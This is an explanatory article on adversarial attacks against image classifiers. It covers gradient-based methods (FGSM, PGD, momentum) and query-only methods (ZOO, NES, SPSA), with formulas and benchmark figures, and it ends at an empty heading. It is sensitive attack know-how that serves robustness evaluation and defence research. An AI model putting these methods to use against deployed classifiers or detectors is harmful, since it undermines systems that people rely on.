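# Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on image classifiers, and how well uncertainty detects them

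## Adversarial images and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In an image, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after a little noise is added. The noise looks random, but the attacker has to compute it, because truly random noise seldom changes the label.

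Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites work from 2004 on linear spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues found adversarial examples for neural networks by following a gradient, which requires full access to the model. Later attackers learned to work without that access by sending images to the model and using its answers. Defenders have tried to detect altered images by checking whether the classifier is unusually uncertain about them.

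### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image of *h* by *w* pixels as a vector of *hw* intensities, each scaled between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Research in this field often uses three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes). A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

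The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the *K* logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

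Softmax converts the logits into values that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the largest value. For example, if the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the label is "cat". These values follow the arithmetic of probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a network is right 84% of the time when its output is 0.84.

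A loss function measures how badly the output fits the correct label *y*. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy, −log *p<sub>y</sub>*. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a fox. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many labelled images. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

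An attacker swaps the roles. As Mądry and colleagues explain, the weights now stay fixed and the image becomes the variable. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for every pixel value, 3,072 of them for CIFAR-10, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already relies on, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient out for the cross-entropy:

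$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Since *p<sub>y</sub>* − 1 is negative, a step along the first term lowers the correct class's logit. A step along the second term raises the other logits, each in proportion to its class's current probability. Both terms shrink towards zero as *p<sub>y</sub>* approaches 1, and eventually the computer rounds them to zero. An attacker can therefore have no gradient to follow when the network is very confident, even if there are adversarial examples nearby.

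### The attacker's problem

Take an image *x* with correct label *y*, a classifier *g* and a loss *L*. The attacker looks for an altered image *x′* that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; L(g(x'), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^d$$

The first condition keeps *x′* inside a norm ball around the original image. The ball's radius *ε* is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The second condition keeps every pixel value within the range of a valid image.

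The attacker wants a wrong label, but a label either changes or doesn't, so it provides no useful gradient. The attacker instead uses the loss, which has a gradient but only roughly tracks whether the label is wrong. With ten classes and natural logarithms, a cross-entropy below 0.69 means the correct class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. Above 2.30, the correct class has less than a tenth, so some other class has more and the label is wrong. Between those values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the label is right.

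Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that alters the label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness for both versions of the problem, as the worst loss within a fixed budget or as the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example. Results are naturally reported as success rates under the first definition and as distances under the second.

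Attackers also differ in what they count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and the success rate of one kind can't be used to estimate that of the other. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Some evaluations do nearly that. In AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks assembled by Croce and Hein, two of the four components target nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

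### What a budget of 8/255 allows

A norm measures the size of a change as a single number, and different norms permit very different changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, however many values change. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 measure is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

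Most image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. With *ε* = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, an attacker can change the red, green and blue values of every pixel, each by at most eight levels up or down, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

All the pixels share a single L2 budget. A common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets the attacker move one value by half its full range or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each. Moving every value by eight levels, as the L-infinity budget permits, would give an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

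These figures are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, set budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, following earlier papers that had chosen budgets small enough to leave the true label unchanged. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses these settings to analyse 186 models from the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% after AutoAttack. Changes of at most eight levels out of 256 therefore make the best-defended model mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. Across the 98 models in that category, the average robust accuracy, or share of test images still labelled correctly after an attack, is 53.44%.

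A value of *ε* can mislead if the scale of the inputs isn't given, even when the norm is known. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet picture with *ε* = 0.007. That was the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, once GoogLeNet had converted the pixels to its own number range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

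Norm balls also poorly represent what real attackers do, as Carlini and colleagues concede. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. NIST describes a case in which real attackers worked differently. A commercial detector of phishing pages passed the inputs it was uncertain about to human analysts, and researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such inputs. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation.

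### Sorting attacks by access

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. The loss, the label and the norm ball cover the first two. Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks differ in what the attacker knows, and the clearest classification is still the one in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017). It groups attacks by the information they use and avoids labels such as "oracle attack" that don't specify this information.

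An attacker who has the architecture and weights can compute exact derivatives of the loss by backpropagation. Attacks that use these derivatives are called gradient-based. Examples include the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many. The momentum iterative method (MIM, also called MI-FGSM) also takes many steps but, unlike PGD, adds momentum by accumulating the gradient across them.

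An attacker without the weights may still be able to submit images and read the replies, for instance through a paid cloud service. If the replies contain probabilities or logits, the attacker can use a score-based attack, which repeatedly changes the image and keeps the changes that move the scores toward a misclassification. If the replies contain only the predicted label, the attacker needs a decision-based attack, which has much less information to work with because most small changes don't alter the label. Brendel and colleagues considered the label-only case the realistic one because deployed systems rarely expose their scores.

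The remaining method is a transfer attack. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it with full access, and applies them to the target. This can work because an image that fools one network often fools others.

An attacker's access is separate from the method they use, though. Someone who holds the weights can also run the network and read its scores and labels, so they can use every gradient-free attack too. When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, it is typically because the gradients were zero, noisy or misleading, a condition called gradient masking. It does not mean that knowing less about the model helps the attacker.

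Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows a principle from cryptography that only a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, may stay hidden. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Against a detector, an adaptive attacker tries to change the classifier's label and avoid detection at the same time.

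### Where usage differs

Authors use these names differently, which affects how their results should be read. They disagree most about how to classify transfer attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists training a proxy model and transferring from it among score-based, and hence gradient-free, techniques. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) puts transfer attacks under decision-based attacks, since labels from the target are enough to train the proxy. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, count them as gradient-based, and NIST lists them separately.

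The term "black-box" is also ambiguous. Many authors use it for an attacker who can only query the model, but *Keep It Real* (2025) uses it for an attacker who does not know that a defence exists and may well have the classifier's gradients.

*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) classifies AutoAttack and one of its components, Auto-PGD, as score-based attacks, which it defines as needing no input gradients. But Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and it makes a backward pass through the network at every iteration. Of AutoAttack's four parts, two are forms of Auto-PGD and a third, FAB, also uses gradients. Only Square Attack, a random search, works from scores. The paper also reports that a detector trained on gradient-based attacks catches score-based ones such as Square Attack and Auto-PGD. Only the Square Attack result supports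 that claim, since the Auto-PGD result shows a detector trained on some gradient-based attacks catching another.

From here on, a "gradient-free" attack is one that uses only the target's outputs. This includes attacks that estimate a gradient from those outputs, because they don't use backpropagation. Transfer attacks are a separate category, and AutoAttack combines gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

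### Networks that carry their own uncertainty

A single network's softmax output gives little sign of an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to MNIST digits with a large perturbation budget of 0.25, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A Bayesian neural network offers more to look at. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight; a Bayesian one has a probability distribution over its weights, in which settings that explain the training data well are more probable than settings that explain them badly. To classify an image, the user draws *T* complete sets of weights *θ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *θ<sub>T</sub>* from this distribution, runs the image through each of the resulting networks and averages their softmax outputs:

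$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \theta_t)$$

If three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.6, and the spread among the three can still be examined. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners approximate it. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and one popular shortcut is to leave it on at prediction time.

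Sampled networks that all fit the training data should mostly agree on ordinary images. But an adversarial image may fall where the training data do little to constrain the networks' predictions, so that the networks disagree or their averaged prediction spreads over several classes. An uncertainty-based detector measures this disagreement or spread for each incoming image and flags the image if the measurement exceeds a threshold.

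## How the fast gradient and momentum iterative attacks work

FGSM and MIM both raise a classifier's loss by moving pixel values up or down according to the sign of a gradient. The basic iterative method and PGD came after FGSM and before MIM, which builds directly on the basic iterative method.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Very close to an image *x*, the loss changes almost linearly. If the attacker changes pixel value *i* by *δ<sub>i</sub>*, then

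$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker choose each *δ<sub>i</sub>* separately, anywhere from −*ε* to *ε*. The sum is largest when every term in it is as large as possible, so the attacker adds *ε* where the derivative is positive and subtracts *ε* where it is negative. This is the rule that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method:

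$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by *ε* times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The size of a nonzero derivative doesn't affect the step, so FGSM changes a pixel by *ε* whether its derivative is 3 or 0.001. A pixel stays unchanged only if its derivative is exactly zero, so FGSM does nothing when the whole gradient is zero. Under an L2 budget, the best step is proportional to the gradient.

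Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have an average magnitude of *m*, the sign step changes the total by *εmn*. This effect grows with the number of pixels, while the limit on each pixel stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 and weights of magnitude 0.01, the total changes by 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically changes it by about 0.017, because most of the contributions cancel. The ratio between the two is the square root of *n*, which is 55 here and 388 for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

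Because logistic regression computes a linear score, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging change that alters no pixel by more than *ε*. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered by FGSM with *ε* = 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that FGSM works because deep networks are nearly linear, since their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. Many networks are linear only within small regions of the input space, with a different slope in each region. The straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, more than a line in a random direction does. This shows that the two images don't lie in a single linear region, but not how much the slope changes at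 each crossing. FGSM only needs the signs of the derivatives to stay mostly the same, so it can work even if the explanation is wrong.

### When one step overshoots

A large step can overshoot the peak when the loss curves. Suppose that moving one pixel value by *δ* levels changes the loss by 2*δ* − *δ*²/4. The slope at the original image is 2, so with a budget of eight levels, FGSM takes all eight, and the linear approximation gives a gain of 16. The actual gain is zero, because the loss peaks at four levels, with a gain of 4, and falls back to its original value at eight. An attacker who moved one level at a time and recalculated the slope after each move would stop at the peak.

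Larger budgets did little to help FGSM on ImageNet. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report error rates between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which introduced MIM, tried budgets from 1 to 40 levels against the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. FGSM's success rate fell at the larger budgets, while iterative attacks quickly reached 100% as the budget grew.

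Single-step attacks are also easy to train against. Kurakin and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds attack images to a network's training data, with FGSM images. The network then classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of eight levels, compared with 76.6% of clean images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the resulting pattern. They trained another network on a one-step attack that avoids this problem by targeting the least likely class. This network was 74.5% accurate against that attack at eight levels, but only 3.0% accurate when the same attack was run in many small steps. Evaluating a defence with FGSM alone can therefore overstate its strength.

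### Small steps and random starts

The simplest remedy is to repeat FGSM with a smaller step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM), which other authors call I-FGSM:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right) \right\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

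Clipping moves each value back to the nearest one within *ε* of the original and within the valid range. With a budget of eight levels, a red value of 250 can end up anywhere from 242 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used a step *α* of one level and slightly more steps than a value needs to change by the full budget, for example 10 steps for a budget of 8. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

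BIM always starts from the original image, where the gradient can be misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that training on one-step attacks can make the loss jagged near each image, so that the local gradient is worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. To avoid this, the paper proposed taking a small random step before computing the gradient. Against one adversarially trained network, a random step followed by one gradient step did better than two gradient steps.

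PGD combines small steps with a random start. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which the attacker picks a random point in the norm ball, takes sign steps from there and projects the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever it leaves the ball. In the L-infinity norm, this projection is the same as BIM's clipping. In the L2 norm, it shrinks the whole change until its length is *ε*. Some papers use the name PGD even when the attack starts from the original image, which makes the L-infinity version identical to BIM.

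A random start lets the attacker run PGD repeatedly and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at points far apart, but the final losses for any one image were almost the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better points than PGD. Their experiment supports this less strongly than it would seem from the number of runs, because every run followed gradients of the same loss function and would be affected by any fault in them.

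With a fixed step size, PGD can also get stuck in a loop. If the loss is highest just outside the ball, the attack reaches the boundary and then steps back and forth across the best point it can reach, overshooting each time. Each move depends only on the current image, so once the attack returns exactly to an earlier image, it repeats the same moves forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that this often happens with images on which the attack fails. Stopping at the first repeat left the measured robust accuracy unchanged and saved about 90% of the steps on four of the five defended ImageNet models tested. Loops seldom matter on undefended networks because PGD usually fools them first. It needed a median of three steps to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 at *ε* = 4/255. Doldo and colleagues point out that momentum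 could prevent the loops, since each move would then also depend on earlier gradients.

### Adding momentum

Engineers have long used momentum when training networks. They add up successive gradients so that directions which keep recurring build up and directions which keep reversing cancel out. Dong and colleagues applied the idea to images. MIM starts from the original image, with an accumulated gradient *g*<sub>0</sub> of zero, and repeats two updates for *T* steps:

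$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{ x_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \right\}$$

The decay factor *μ* controls how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. With *μ* = 0 the method reduces to BIM, and with *μ* = 1 the accumulated gradient is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. Since *T* steps of size *ε*/*T* add up to at most *ε*, clipping is needed only to keep pixel values within the valid range. In versions of the attack that use larger steps, clipping also keeps the total change within *ε*.

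Suppose an image has two pixel values, *μ* = 1, and the normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.4) at the first step and (−0.2, 0.8) at the second. At the first step, the accumulated gradient equals the current gradient, so MIM and BIM both raise both values. At the second step, the accumulated gradient is (0.4, 1.2). Both entries are still positive, so MIM raises both values again. BIM uses only the current gradient, so it lowers the first value and raises the second. With a budget of eight levels and two steps of four, MIM ends with changes of (8, 8) and BIM with (0, 8).

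Momentum delays a reversal but doesn't prevent it. If a third gradient of (−0.5, 0.5) followed, the accumulated gradient would become (−0.1, 1.7), and MIM would reverse direction in the first coordinate too. A smaller *μ* makes the reversal happen sooner. In this example, any *μ* below one third would have reversed the first coordinate at the second step.

The normalisation matters because gradients can differ enormously in size from one step to the next. Dividing by the L1 norm makes the absolute entries of each gradient add up to 1. Suppose the network was very confident at first, so the first raw gradient was (0.0006, 0.0004), and the second was (−0.2, 0.8). Their plain sum would be almost identical to the second gradient, whereas normalising them first gives both equal weight.

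### The original MIM experiment

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. Four of the networks were trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially, with attack images that included some computed on several other networks. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16/255, ten steps for the iterative methods and *μ* = 1. The table shows the success rates of images computed on Inception v3, first against that network and then against the other six, which the attacker did not use.

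| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Three adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8–11.3% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1–7.5% |
| MIM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8–15.2% |

Momentum made no visible difference to the attack on the source network, where BIM already succeeded every time. It helped in the transfer attacks, where MIM fooled the other ordinary networks more than twice as often as BIM. The pattern held for all four source networks. When the researchers varied the decay factor from 0 to 2, success peaked at a factor of around 1.

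Attacking several networks at once raised success rates further. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three ordinary networks, computed MIM images against the average and tested them on a fourth. Success rates ranged from 69.6% to 87.9%, depending on which network they held out. When they held out an adversarially trained network and attacked the remaining six, MIM's success rate was between 23.3% and 40.3%. Entries based on MIM won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

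### Why plain iteration transfers badly

Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed that BIM fooled unknown networks less often than FGSM did, even though it was the better attack on a known network. Their ImageNet experiments suggest that the size of the gap depends on which images are counted. Of the FGSM images that fooled one Inception v3 network, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with 46% for BIM. But FGSM fooled the first network less often, so its 56% is a share of fewer images. When all attacked images are counted, the second network misclassified 52% of the FGSM images and 51% of the BIM images. The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled the first network almost every time but transferred much less well on both measures, at 13% and 32%.

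Kurakin and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that iterative attacks overfit to the network on which the attacker computes them. Dong and colleagues developed the idea. Networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small regions of error that the others lack. BIM increases the loss greedily at each step and can end up in such a region, where the loss is high for that network alone. FGSM takes a single coarse step and has little chance to exploit these regions. Momentum moves the image past some of them and towards regions where other networks err as well.

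Two of their measurements fit this account. As they increased the number of steps from one to ten, BIM's transfer success gradually fell while MIM's stayed high. MIM's successive updates also pointed in more similar directions than BIM's. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that steadier updates also move pixels further in total. In the two-pixel example, MIM's change has an L2 length of 11.3 and BIM's has 8, though both stay within the same L-infinity budget. Larger changes usually transfer better, so part of MIM's advantage over BIM may come from using more of the budget. Size can't explain MIM's advantage over FGSM, because FGSM already moves nearly every pixel by the full amount.

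### Transfer results in 2026

By 2026 researchers had proposed more than a hundred transfer attacks, but had often tested them in ways that could not be compared. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reran them under the same conditions. For the comparison below, they computed attacks on a ResNet-50, again with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and applied them to seven other ordinary networks and five defences. Four of the ordinary networks were vision transformers, which did not exist when Dong and colleagues ran their experiment. The last column shows the average success rate over the twelve targets, excluding ResNet-50.

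| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) | Average of the 12 other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| MIM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 90.4% |

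MIM again ranks ahead of FGSM, and FGSM ahead of BIM, but MIM's lead over FGSM is much smaller than in the 2017 experiment. Against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, FGSM did slightly better than MIM, at 15.8% to 13.3%. Some of the averages may overstate what the attacks achieved, because the benchmark's formula doesn't exclude images that a target gets wrong without any attack. An adversarially trained network mislabelled about 40% of the images under each of the three attacks, and these images may account for much of that 40%.

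Newer attacks transfer far better than MIM, and many of them build on it. One group averages gradients from several points near the current image, which steers the attack away from narrow peaks in the loss. MEF, the strongest attack in this group, searches for broad regions where the loss stays high. Another group computes gradients on transformed copies of the image, such as resized, shifted or rotated ones, and usually passes the result to MIM's update rule. OPS belongs to this group and adds random perturbations to the transformations. Limiting every attack to ten steps doesn't equalise computation, because the newer methods may compute many gradients per step where MIM computes one. Even so, a low success rate for transferred MIM images is no longer good evidence that a network is safe from transfer attacks.

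Such tests may also overstate how well a real attacker would do. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual evaluation relies on prior knowledge that a true outsider would lack. In the 2017 experiment, for example, the substitute and the target were both ImageNet classifiers with the same classes. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested many pairs of convolutional networks and found that direct attacks succeeded at fairly consistent rates, while the success of some transferred attacks varied widely from pair to pair. A transfer rate from one substitute is therefore a poor predictor of the rate from another.

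### Adjusting the step size and the loss

When the attacker has the target model's weights, the attack doesn't need to transfer from another model, so researchers have focused on refining its steps and the objective it maximises. Auto-PGD combines momentum with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls. Doldo and colleagues question how much this helps. In their tests, PGD with a fixed step size reduced robust accuracy further than Auto-PGD did on five of seven defended CIFAR models, sometimes by more than ten percentage points.

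Another experiment casts doubt on those Auto-PGD figures. On the CIFAR-10 model Carmon2019, Doldo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under fixed-step PGD. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked what appears to be the same model with the same cross-entropy loss, using momentum and a steadily shrinking step. Their attack reduced robust accuracy to 61.60% in 100 steps. Momentum and a varying step size evidently don't weaken the attack in themselves, so Auto-PGD's weaker result may be due to how it ran in Doldo and colleagues' test.

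Yu and colleagues were mainly concerned with the loss. When a network is very confident, rounding can distort the cross-entropy gradient as well as erase it. Suppose the logits are 40 for the correct class and 20 and 10 for two others. The correct class's probability is about two billionths below 1, so standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The part of the gradient that should lower the correct logit then disappears, while the part that raises the other logits remains as a tiny number. Taking the sign makes the gradient's size irrelevant but can't restore the missing part, so the step may move pixels the wrong way.

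They rescale the logits before computing the loss. Dividing by the gap between the two largest logits, 20 in this case, gives 2, 1 and 0.5. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the correct class's probability drops to 0.63, which restores the full gradient. Yu had proposed this division in earlier work. The 2025 paper adds a further scaling factor, recalculated at every step, that minimizes the worst-case relative rounding error.

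The rescaled loss lowered the measured robust accuracy of all 15 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested at 8/255, usually by two or three percentage points. One model fell from 79.12% to 40.12%, so nearly half of its apparent robustness was due to a faulty attack. Almost all of the improvement came from the original division, and the new scaling factor seldom added more than a tenth of a point. These attacks used PGD with momentum and a shrinking step, whereas MIM uses a fixed step of *ε*/*T*. But MIM ordinarily uses the cross-entropy loss too, and normalising a gradient can't correct the distortion caused by rounding.

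## How gradient-free attacks work

Each image that a gradient-free attacker submits to the target is one query. Queries take time and often cost money, so researchers judge these attacks by how often they succeed and how many queries they need. In a score-based attack, the attacker can estimate a gradient from the scores or search for a better image without one. In a decision-based (label-only) attack, the attacker has to work at the boundary between two classes, because the label changes only there.

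Score-based attackers usually track the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')$$

If a picture of a cat scores 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog, its margin is 0.3. A negative margin means the classifier's label is wrong. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the usual stopping rule, which ends the attack when the margin turns negative or the attacker runs out of queries.

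### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

Each entry of a gradient is a slope, and an attacker can measure a slope by comparing the loss at two nearby points. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, raises one pixel value by a tiny amount *h*, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

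Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is a vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, and *h* is 0.0001. If the two losses are 1.2003 and 1.1999, the slope is 0.0004 divided by 0.0002, or 2.

Estimating the gradient by finite differences takes two queries for each value in the image. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a full estimate takes 6,144 queries. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values and takes 301,056 queries. Ten steps of the basic iterative method on the larger image would need about three million queries, whereas an attacker who has the model's weights needs ten backward passes.

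ZOO avoids computing full gradients. It picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those values and then picks another 128. The quantity it minimises comes from Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack, rewritten to use only the probabilities that the target returns:

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left\{\log f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} \log f_k(x'),\; -\kappa\right\}$$

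The first term keeps the change small, and the second rewards misclassification. The constant *c* sets the balance between them, and *κ* sets how far past the boundary the attack is meant to push the image. The formula uses logarithms because a trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. If a rival class rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the probability barely changes, but its logarithm rises by 2.3.

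For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues also shrank the search space from 268,203 values to 3,072 by computing the noise on a 32 by 32 grid and enlarging it to fit Inception v3's 299 by 299 input. Such coarse noise is not enough for some images. To make the network label a bagel as a grand piano, ZOO had to move to finer grids and concentrate on the regions where earlier changes had been largest. It first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

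### Random directions

The attacker can save queries by changing every pixel value at once. Two queries on opposite sides of the image, along a random direction, give the slope in that direction. Multiplying the direction by its slope, and averaging the results over many directions, gives an estimate of the whole gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, took this estimator from a method called natural evolution strategies (NES):

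$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i$$

*F* is the score the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of a target class. Each direction *u<sub>i</sub>* is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers, and *σ* controls how far the probes are from the current image. The estimate takes 2*n* queries, regardless of the image's size.

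Suppose an image has two values and the true gradient is (3, 1). Along the direction (1, 1) the slope is 4, and multiplying the slope by the direction gives (4, 4). Along (1, −1) the slope is 2, which gives (2, −2). The average of these two results is (3, 1), the true gradient. An attacker can test far fewer directions than a real image has values, so the estimate is noisy, but it is still good enough to guide an attack.

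Ilyas and colleagues run PGD with this estimate in place of the computed gradient. They also describe adding momentum, which makes the attack similar to MIM. The attack returns an image within the perturbation budget as soon as the classifier assigns it the target label, and stops without success after a million queries. It took a median of 11,550 queries on Inception v3, about 2% of what ZOO's formula would need for one full gradient of the same network.

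*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses a close relative called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). Its directions consist of +1s and −1s chosen at random:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \delta v_i) - L(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i^{-1}$$

The last factor contains the reciprocal of each entry of *v<sub>i</sub>*. Since +1 and −1 are their own reciprocals, the calculation is the same as in the two-value example. Gaussian directions would be unsuitable here because some entries would be close to zero and have very large reciprocals. After each step, SPSA projects the image back into the allowed region, as PGD does. The paper reports that SPSA reliably produced adversarial examples, but describes the choice of gradient-free optimiser as relatively unimportant.

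### Searching on scores without a gradient

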